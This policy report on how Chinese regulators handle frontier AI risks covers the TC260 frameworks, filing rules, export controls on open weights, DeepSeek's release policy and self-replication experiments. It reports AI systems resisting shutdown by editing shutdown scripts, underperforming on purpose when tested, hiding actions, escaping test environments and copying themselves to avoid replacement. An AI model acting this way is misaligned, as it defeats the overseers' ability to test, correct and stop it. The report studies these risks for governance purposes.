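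The draft dropped self-replication from the standard that companies have to satisfy. Oddly, a few months later TC260 published the first version of its framework, which companies are free to ignore, and it discussed self-replication at more length than the old standard had.

There may be an innocent explanation. A duty to pay attention does not fit well in a standard whose items an assessor marks as compliant or not, and there was no agreed test for self-replication in 2024. This explanation is less convincing for weapons, because the drafters could have added questions about pathogens and nerve agents to the set a model should refuse.

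### Version 1.0: a possible future

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024 to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic proposal on AI, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report from a European standards project in China. The framework sorts risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, application risks come from how people use it, and derivative risks are its wider effects on society.

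TC260 listed weapons under application risks and was concerned that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It listed loss of control under derivative risks. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

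None of this created a duty. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 of the framework a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. The law firm DLA Piper's note *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) points out that TC260 listed the risks without grading them by severity. TC260 suggested special rules for AI systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but left the level to be set later. Such a rule would have been the first in China to depend on what a model can do rather than on its audience.

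### Version 2.0: a sudden leap, and open models

In version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, TC260 added that loss of control might begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which the AI would acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (The Straits Times). China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in governance logic in a commentary on the CAC's website. He wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

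The most detailed English analysis of version 2.0 is by Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They consider its passage on weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably includes knowledge with military uses. TC260 was concerned that extremists and terrorists could get at this knowledge through systems that look up documents as they answer. (Confusingly, the English text calls this "loss of control" over knowledge and capabilities, which has nothing to do with an AI escaping.)

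TC260 paired the risks with countermeasures:

- For weapons, developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data.
- For loss of control, they should build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and people should keep the final decision at critical stages.
- For open models, which criminals could retrain into "malicious models", TC260 suggested only better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying.

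The first two measures could in principle become filing requirements. Officials already ask for samples of training data and could search them for weapons research. They could also ask a company to demonstrate its off switch, although a switch on the company's servers would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. A highly capable model with few users could therefore rank as risky, which is hardly possible under the public-opinion test. But the scheme was still fairly abstract, and TC260 left each industry's regulators to adapt it.

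### Version 3.0: models that deceive their testers

The government issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). By then TC260 could draw on industry reports of models misbehaving, and its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a box on them. Some models refused to shut down and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish a task. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Still others broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

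TC260 lists this behaviour under inherent risks in the section on model safety, alongside familiar faults such as made-up answers. In version 1.0, the closest equivalent was a distant social risk. The change matters for the filing because officials can test a model for faults but can do little with speculation about society. However, TC260 adds that this kind of behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

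Version 3.0 also adds a section on cyberattacks. TC260 expects AI to let people with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving orders in ordinary language. It also describes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) that start an attack unprompted while pursuing a legitimate goal. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will go beyond human foresight and control.

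TC260 wants work on shared rules for "catastrophic" AI risks and a system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It calls for timely measures against risks to national security and human survival. That could support a decision to stop a model, but the same set of principles makes promoting innovation the first priority. TC260 also does not name an authority to take the measures or a level of risk that would trigger them.

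### The agent guidelines and the CAC's warning about biology

In May 2026, between versions 2.0 and 3.0, the CAC itself took up some of the same concerns in guidelines on AI agents, issued with other government bodies. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

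Reuters describes these as requirements. But guidelines normally have no legal force of their own, so a company that ignored them would probably not be penalized for that alone. Officials could still judge an agent against them when they review it for filing. Operational loss of control seems to mean a fairly ordinary failure, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, rather than an AI seeking power.

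Concordia AI headlined its brief of 10 September 2026 "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". AIxBio risks are dangers where AI and biology meet, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. A warning from the CAC carries more weight than the same warning from a standards committee because the CAC decides on filings, but it sets no requirement for what a model must be unable to do.

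Other parts of the government had been slower to mention biological risks from AI. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the State Council's information office called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its section on biological weapons did not mention AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* suggests the difference may simply be because China had just co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemicals.

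The same newsletter covers a report from a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Its roughly 40 Chinese and foreign contributors proposed international emergency procedures that would include suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. That is close to a power to block a model as dangerous, but the proposal does not appear in the official summaries of the conference's main sessions.

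### Legal routes to a refusal

An official who wanted to refuse a model over one of these dangers would need a legal basis. Some possible bases already exist, and others would require new rules.

| Route | Usable today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on content that endangers national security | Yes, mainly for what a model says | A definition of a dangerous capability, a threshold and a test |
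| A new mandatory standard | No | The standard itself |
| A change to the filing rules | Not in writing, though officials could ask for more in practice | Test methods, a pass mark and a duty to report capabilities |
| A general AI law | No | An official public draft |
| Ethics review | Yes, but the CAC does not run it | Detailed criteria for dangerous capabilities |

Article 4 of the Interim Measures forbids content that endangers national security. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus could fall under this ban or the one on promoting terrorism. If a model gave testers such instructions, they could cite a written rule as the reason for sending it back.

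Self-replication is a harder case because a model that copies itself to another server has not produced any forbidden content. Officials would have to argue that the whole service endangers national security. They might succeed, since the CAC withheld its full decision on DiDi on national security grounds and few companies would want to contest such a claim in court.

The ban also doesn't specify how much danger is too much. An ordinary biology textbook would help a weapon-maker a little. To distinguish a dangerous model from a textbook, regulators would need a threshold for uplift, measured, for example, by how much further a novice gets with the model than with a search engine. Without one, Beijing's office could clear a model that Guangdong's would hold back.

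Standards bodies could fill this gap with a mandatory standard that names dangerous capabilities, specifies tests for them and sets limits. TC260 has the people to draft one. It recently set up an AI safety working group, whose early tasks might include updating the committee's list of planned standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In May 2026, the group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting with more than 350 representatives (Trivium China, *China holds major AI safety standards meeting*, 2026).

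More is known about the plans for agents. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) finds that the report is mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy. The proposed standards cover testing, connections between agents and the classification of applications, none of which is a limit on what a model may be able to do.

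The quickest route would be to change the filing rules. TC260 took only about four months, from October 2023 to February 2024, to turn the first draft of its requirements into the version that companies used. It could restore the dropped passage on weapons and self-replication and add questions, tasks and a pass mark.

Officials might not need new written rules to check for these risks, since their tests already go beyond the published standard. A provincial office could ask a developer for evidence that its model does not help with biological weapons, and withhold the filing number until the developer answers.

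Publishing a power to reject models for their capabilities could cause the CAC a legal problem, because a departmental rule cannot create a licence and such a power would look very much like one. The CAC may prefer to keep the power informal or wait for the legislature to act. Either way, a developer could still use a rejected model internally.

**A general AI law** could solve both problems, since it can create licences and cover models before release. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led work on one of the model AI laws, has proposed a legal "safety valve". It would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, with strict conditions to prevent abuse (Concordia AI, *#24*). Giving this power to the cabinet rather than the CAC makes sense, since a suspension could take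 away a leading company's main product.

Other scholars have put less emphasis on extreme risks. In April 2026 a group at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" that would leave the details to later rules. It would ban uses of AI that harm national security or support terrorism. Its high-risk category includes AI with capabilities for "social mobilization" or "cross-border diffusion" that could cause systemic risk, which seems closer to the CAC's existing concerns than to a test for self-replication. The same month, two articles in state media argued against a unified AI law, one of them because conditions were "not ripe".

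Of the existing procedures, only the industry ministry's ethics review clearly applies before a model is finished. Under the ministry's measures of April 2026, universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. A committee could therefore object to a project such as building a self-replicating agent.

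A company's own committee is unlikely to stop its most important model. The company can send the review to an outside centre instead, but the same centre cannot do both rounds of review for one project. Two technical institutes plan to write standards for these reviews, so reviewers may get more specific criteria.

### The missing duty to report

Officials can use any of these routes only if they know what a model can do. Neither the Interim Measures nor the filing standard requires a developer to report dangerous capabilities, as opposed to illegal content or illegal use. If a company's engineers discover that their model can break out of a test environment, they have no clear duty to tell the CAC.

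Suppose a company in Shenzhen finds that its new model sometimes copies itself to a rented server when it encounters its developers' plans to replace it. The company applies for a filing anyway, hoping to fix the problem later. The application does not require a report on this kind of behaviour. Provincial testers ask the model thousands of questions, mostly about politics. The model answers them well, and the company receives a filing number.

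Suppose an engineer warns the provincial office about a fault in a model. Officials can keep asking for changes until the company shows it has fixed the fault. If the company replies that the model meets every published pass mark, officials can cite national security, which has a debatable basis in law, or the framework's loss-of-control principle, which has no basis in law. The model would probably stay offline whichever argument they used.

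### Xi's speech and Chen's article

How far officials would go also depends on what they think their superiors want. In July 2026 Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He told the authorities to pay close attention to the intrinsic and derivative risks of AI, and said AI should "always remain under human control" (The Straits Times). "Intrinsic" and "derivative" match two of the three families of risk in TC260's framework, so the specialists' vocabulary seems to have reached China's top leaders.

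Xi chairs the commission that the CAC serves, so any official who wants to hold back a worrying model can use this sentence as support. The sentence also makes it riskier for officials to approve a model that later causes an incident. But it does not specify what "human control" requires of a model, and companies can agree with it without changing anything.

Xi also did not suggest that China should slow down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that he repeated in Washington in September that AI must stay under human control, but that neither government agreed to slow anything down. When the head of Anthropic, an American developer, proposed a coordinated approach to slowing frontier AI, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The ministry was partly responding to an American company that it distrusts, so its answer is weaker evidence of how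 the CAC would treat a dangerous Chinese model.

In a magazine published by the CAC that month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named six principal risks, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen first warns that hostile forces will use generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, then turns to cyberattacks, foreign spying, data leaks, foreign technology restrictions, outdated laws and warfare. The newspaper's account does not mention biological weapons or an AI that escapes control.

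Chen did ask for much of what regulators would need to refuse a model because of its capabilities. He called for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and specific laws on AI research and development as well as its use. Laws on research could apply to a model long before its developer offers it to the public. Chen, who heads the civilian intelligence service, may also want a larger role for his ministry.

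However, the cyberattacks that most worried Chen were foreign. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's critical infrastructure. The CAC cannot remove that threat by refusing filings, because neither company offers its models in China. Officials who share his worry might want Chinese developers to release strong hacking models sooner, so that Chinese defenders can use them.

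### Early versions of rules, or only a sign of concern?

Sheehan and Singer think the frameworks may be a preview of binding rules, and they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 published a plan for standards to implement it. The plan included frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks.

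Standards for labelling AI-generated content moved quickly from plan to enforcement. They were part of the January 2025 plan and took effect that September, and by April 2026 the CAC was penalising ByteDance over missing labels. If standards on loss of control had moved as quickly, companies would already be testing for it.

But labelling had a head start, because the deep synthesis provisions had required labels since January 2023. The CAC had also long cared about fake videos, and an inspector can see whether a label is missing. Self-replication has been in the framework for more than two years but is still not in the filing standard. A standard for it would also need a kind of test that Chinese regulators have not used in the filing process.

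On the other reading, the frameworks express real concern, but whether a model gets its number still depends on content control. The best evidence for this is that the drafters dropped the passage from the filing standard when they had to choose what companies would be tested on. TC260's 2025 emergency response guidelines also support this reading, since they mention frontier risks only briefly, as AI Safety in China noted. Sheehan and Singer also doubt that content control will lose its priority.

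A report from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, helps explain why. In November 2025 CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon. It added that foreign safety tests usually emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT does not speak for the CAC, and it wrote the report before the incidents of 2026. The news agency AFP reported in September 2026 that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*).

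The second reading fits the filing as it works today. The first may come to fit some dangers sooner than others. Help with weapons would be the easiest danger to add because the existing procedure could cover it. Officials could have companies filter weapons research out of their training data, add questions on the subject to the refusal test and score the answers separately. That would give officials a written ground for refusing a filing, though it would not measure what a determined expert could get out of the model.

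Hacking gets more political attention, but it is harder to set a pass mark for it. A model that can find software flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix those flaws, and the government wants Chinese companies to have good defences. A rule on hacking might therefore limit who can use a model instead of keeping it off the market.

Self-replication and loss of control will probably take longest, because they require capability tests rather than questions sent through a test account. If some models deliberately perform below their ability when they detect a test, as TC260 now warns, a simple pass mark could favour the models that do this best.

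## Who decides when a developer publishes a model's weights?

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. The CAC's filing rules cover services, so a company that only publishes weights probably does not need a filing number. Since 16 October 2026 companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before they export some advanced AI technologies, and this seems to include publishing the weights of the largest models. But registration involves no safety test, and the ministry plans to license open releases automatically. The most detailed safety conditions for open releases come from a developer, DeepSeek, which published them in December.

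### A file instead of a service

The filing procedure is mostly designed for companies that run their models themselves. Officials test the model through accounts the company provides and can later order corrections or a suspension, which the company can carry out because it controls the servers.

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control. It has less say over how others use the model, and the safety filters on its own servers do not come with the weights (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). People who download the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. If officials later order a correction, the developer can fix its next version but not the copies on other people's computers.

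As a content regulator, the CAC can leave published weights alone and regulate the services that people in China build on them. If someone in Brazil runs a Chinese model and asks it about Tiananmen Square, the Chinese public never sees the answer. A company that uses the same weights to run a public chatbot in China becomes the provider of that chatbot and has to file.

That approach does not work for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Someone in another country who gets help from a downloaded model can still attack people or computers in China. The cost of hardware gives some protection. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of it to run at full capacity, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* But attackers can rent hardware, and a smaller or slower setup may be enough for them.

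### Does publishing weights need a filing?

The Interim Measures do not mention weights or open-source models. Article 2 covers only services to the public, including those offered through a programming interface, where the developer still runs the model and answers each request. On an ordinary reading, publishing weights for download is not a service, because the developer supplies a file and may never learn who uses it.

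Lawfare also describes the filing as a duty of firms that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public, and says their self-assessment reports run to more than 100 pages. In Sabio's view, hosting someone else's open model probably requires a full filing, which is consistent with Lawfare's description. If so, one service's filing does not cover other services that use the same weights.

Officials may still have some authority over published weights. The deep synthesis provisions extend the algorithm filing to companies that supply the technology behind a service, which arguably includes a laboratory whose weights run dozens of Chinese chatbots. This is only the lighter filing, but officials have reportedly demanded the stricter one for some business products that Article 2 does not clearly cover, so they might do the same for downloads. During the 2026 campaign against AI "chaos", they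 also took down nine open datasets, even though datasets, like weights, are not services. They could presumably tell a Chinese website to remove a model's weights, but copies on foreign sites would stay up.

For the best-known developers the question rarely matters, because they also run chatbots or sell access to their models in China and need a filing for that. But the Interim Measures do not require them to wait for the filing number before they upload the weights. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou applies for a filing and publishes its model's weights the same week. Provincial officials test the chatbot for two months and send it back twice. The officials have kept the chatbot from the Chinese public during that time, as the rules require, but companies abroad may have been running the model for most of it.

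The published model may also differ from the one filed, which would help explain why American researchers found much less censorship in downloaded models.

### Has Beijing chosen openness?

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the world must encourage "open source and openness". That was the first of his four points, and the second was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina, argued in August that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. He disagreed with some observers, who had concluded that China was committed to open models whatever the risk.

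The wording of Xi's speech commits him to little. The phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that in March the state news agency Xinhua applied "open-sourcing" to the design of AI chips. Officials could therefore stop the release of open models and still say they support open source.

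Webster has no doubt that the government could stop a company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That inference is plausible for Kimi K3. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Moonshot announced the model on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July, so officials had 11 days to object to a very prominent model. The inference is weaker for less prominent releases, because no filing rule required officials to examine the weights first and they may not have looked.

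Open models also benefit China considerably. They showed that the country was not as far behind as many had thought, and they put Chinese technology into products around the world. They also help developers that are short of chips, because other companies can run the models for users those developers could not serve themselves.

Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models to organise, because people in China have to get past identity checks and surveillance to reach a large audience. He thinks a cyberattack is more likely to change officials' minds, though Chinese systems were already vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by states such as the US, and other attackers would need skill and computing power as well as a good model. If someone showed that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen, leaders might impose new controls, or they might decide that keeping certain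 information out of the training data was enough.

He also suggests that officials may be counting on China's lag behind the United States. By the Silicon Valley consensus he cites, the best open Chinese models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones. American companies would therefore probably run into a new danger first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. For this to work, the Americans would have to notice the danger and make it public, and Chinese officials would have to act before a Chinese developer uploaded a model with the same problem, because they could not recall the weights afterward.

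Cheung and Wang (2026) saw a clearer direction the same month. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, they expected Beijing to let developers release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. In the July talks with companies about limiting foreign access, officials had considered export restrictions or licences that might also cover open models, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE's summary of Reuters' reporting. The officials also said they could make stealing or leaking a Chinese company's model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

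The rules that the government proposed in October do have tiers. For open releases, though, they are much milder than either account suggested.

### The draft export list

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

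The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. According to Xinhua, the banned technologies include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would only be restricted. A laboratory whose general-purpose model does both might struggle to tell which rule applied.

The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian described the thresholds for large models, and The Next Web's report of its post appears in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). A model would fall under the controls if it met any one of three conditions:

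- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights.
- Its capabilities rank in the global top ten.

The first two conditions can give very different results because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token of training text. A hypothetical model that has 2.5 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. It would still be on the list because of its size. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would be on the list too.

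Whether a model meets the top-ten condition depends on other companies' models. A model could meet it at release and drop out of the top ten a few months later. Someone would also have to choose the ranking, and different tests rank models differently.

Models trained on what China classifies as "important data" would be restricted at any size. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

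The effect on a company would depend on how it takes a restricted model abroad:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign users reach the model through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| Installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export that can get an automatic licence |
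| Publishes the model openly for the first time | An export that gets an automatic licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption for online access shows that the ministries are not mainly trying to control what users can do with a model. A foreign hacker could use a restricted model through its Chinese developer's website without this counting as an export. The developer could at least watch for abuse and close the account, which it could not do if the hacker had the weights.

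In published answers to reporters, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the AI controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The ministry was worried that malicious-code technology could reach hostile groups and help them attack infrastructure or military systems. This concern is much closer to the frontier risks than anything in the filing standard. But the spokesperson stressed that the vast majority of AI technology would remain free to export.

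### Registration before the list is final

The duty to register began on the day of the announcement, although the draft controls are not yet in force. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October.

Companies must register if they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The commerce ministry can require registration in other cases by issuing a notice. Each company decides whether its technology is on the list.

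The company gives details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the deal's expected value. The main items in the announcement do not include test results or evidence that a model is safe. The ministry says it wants to gauge demand for these exports and guard against potential export risks.

Even so, this is probably the first binding duty in China that depends on how large or capable a model is. TC260 had only suggested such a duty. The commerce ministry, rather than the CAC, runs the procedure, which applies only when technology leaves the country.

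### When is a model already public?

Announcement No. 48 excludes technology that has already become public through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. A model is not yet public when its developer first uploads it, so the exclusion may not cover that first release, although it could be read as exempting all open models because publishing the weights makes them public.

The ministry's answers support the narrower reading, because they exclude technology that is already public from the controls but require an automatic licence for open-sourcing AI technology. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also distinguishes between models that companies have already opened and those they open in future. So the exclusion covers Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July, but a new model of the same size would need an automatic licence.

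The ministry describes automatic licensing as roughly "report and export at once", which leaves hardly any time to examine a model. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them or install them abroad without a licence. The government can therefore stop an open release under these rules only before the weights are first published, and it does not currently plan to do so.

Automatic licensing presumably applies only to restricted technologies, because Chinese law does not allow licences for banned ones. If so, a developer could not openly publish a model trained on core data or a tool built to generate malicious code.

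Updates are a harder case because retraining an open model produces weights that nobody has published, and their first release would probably count as a new export. Developers also usually publish weights without the training data and much of the code, so a company might still need a licence to share that material with a foreign partner.

It is less clear how the interim registration applies to an open release, since none of the listed situations mentions one. The closest is licensing technology in China for use abroad. DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people anywhere use, change and sell them, so an open release fits that description fairly well. But the registration form does not suit an open release, which has no particular recipient or destination and usually no price.

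### DeepSeek and MiniMax get clearance

The government seems to have accepted registrations for open releases. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, which is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports that neither company immediately replied to requests for comment. The next day Yuyuan Tantian added that internet users abroad had called for other Chinese open models to follow.

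Foreign markets were open to the two companies before the clearances. People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, and online access does not require registration. The clearances matter for companies that want to transfer a model abroad or let others run it there.

The announcement came six days after registration began. Officials could hardly have tested the models for dangerous capabilities in that time, and Announcement No. 48 did not require them to. The reports do not name the models, so the clearances may cover particular releases or everything the two companies publish.

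Registering normally just gives officials information, but Yuyuan Tantian wrote in its post that the companies had obtained rights. The commerce ministry could turn registration into something close to a licence, as the CAC did with its filing, especially since the ministry can demand registration in cases that the announcement does not list.

For now, the people involved describe the system as lenient. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers at Beijing Dacheng Law Offices who took part in the consultations, said that some of the AI controls had changed after the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Concordia AI headlined its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight".

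Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries have changed it since, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. Companies still have to register until one takes effect.

### DeepSeek's rules for itself

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which others call frontier risks. National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reports that the company describes the policy as an internal framework. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, including self-replication.

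DeepSeek now approves hosted services and open weights separately, so a model that is safe enough for the company's website does not automatically qualify for download. Before an open release, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that run on its servers, because people who download the weights will not have those filters. DeepSeek looks at what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work, according to Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

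The company then compares the model with the strongest open model available and with the leading closed models that people can reach through an interface. The most detailed English account, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for each of the four risks:

| Level | The model's ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
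|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, testing without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No open release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

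A red-line analysis compares the risk remaining after safeguards with a level the company has decided not to reach. DeepSeek takes its categories of red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

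Rating each risk separately prevents a low overall score from hiding a dangerous ability. A model could be mediocre at most things and still be the best open model for planning a biological attack. Under DeepSeek's scheme, that model would be L2 or L3 for biology, and the committee would have to approve its release.

The comparison with existing models makes sense for a single release. If people can already download something more dangerous, one more model probably adds little. But the baseline changes as new models are published. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and DeepSeek's new model scores 65, which makes it L2. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model becomes L1, though it is no safer. If several companies reasoned this way, each could release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and open models could become very dangerous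 without any one release looking like a large change.

The red lines are supposed to prevent this at the higher levels, because they do not depend on what competitors have released. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders will have trouble checking whether an L3 model had that margin. DeepSeek does promise to state in each model's documentation which risks it assessed and why it published the model.

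DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. The company also separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release. But most committee members are employees, and some work on the products whose release they may have to stop. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

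None of the reports mentions a regulator requiring the policy. The committee is a partial exception, because the industry ministry's April 2026 measures require AI companies to set up ethics committees. But they do not include DeepSeek's three levels or its rule that a hosted model needs separate approval before the company publishes its weights. The CAC could adopt such a rule more easily than most regulators, since Guangdong's officials already ask for a test account with the moderation layer switched off.

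### Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba

Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

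Removing material from the training data suits open-weight models better than adding filters, because the change stays with the model when someone downloads it. A skilled user could train the model on the missing material, but would have to collect it and pay for the computing. The version 2.0 framework had recommended removing data on weapons. Neither the Interim Measures nor the filing standard requires developers to remove data on hacking, and Moonshot seems to have done so voluntarily.

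Moonshot published its model's weights on 4 November, almost three weeks after the registration duty took effect, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If the model crossed any of the three thresholds, which is likely for a successor to Kimi K3, Moonshot should have registered first. Yuyuan Tantian's October post had named only DeepSeek and MiniMax.

Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, as Concordia AI reported on 10 September. In a staged release, a developer usually limits access to some users or to its own service before publishing the weights. This lets it watch for misuse and fix problems while it still controls every copy. Neither the filing rules nor Announcement No. 48, which came out the following month, requires this. Moonshot also waited 11 days to publish the weights of Kimi K3 and 12 days for K3.1 Pro, though it may have done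 so for commercial or technical reasons.

Alibaba's release decisions show how hard it is to tell such reasons apart. Earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own interface. Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business and earns more when customers use the model there. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top models and asked outside companies that run them for a share of their revenue.

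## Could the authorities recognise a dangerous model in time?

Chinese officials could probably recognise some kinds of dangerous model if they tested for them. They get access to a service before the public does, and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai already test models for hacking, biological risks and loss of control. But the officials mostly check content, and the researchers mostly test models after release. No published rule requires the CAC to use the researchers' methods or act on their results.

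### Models that copy themselves

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models could replicate themselves. The researchers connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, then told it to start a working copy of itself on the same machine. In ten trials each, Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded five times and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 nine times. The team said AI had crossed a "red line". In a follow-up in March 2025 they tested 32 AI systems, and 11 succeeded, including one small enough to run on a personal computer.

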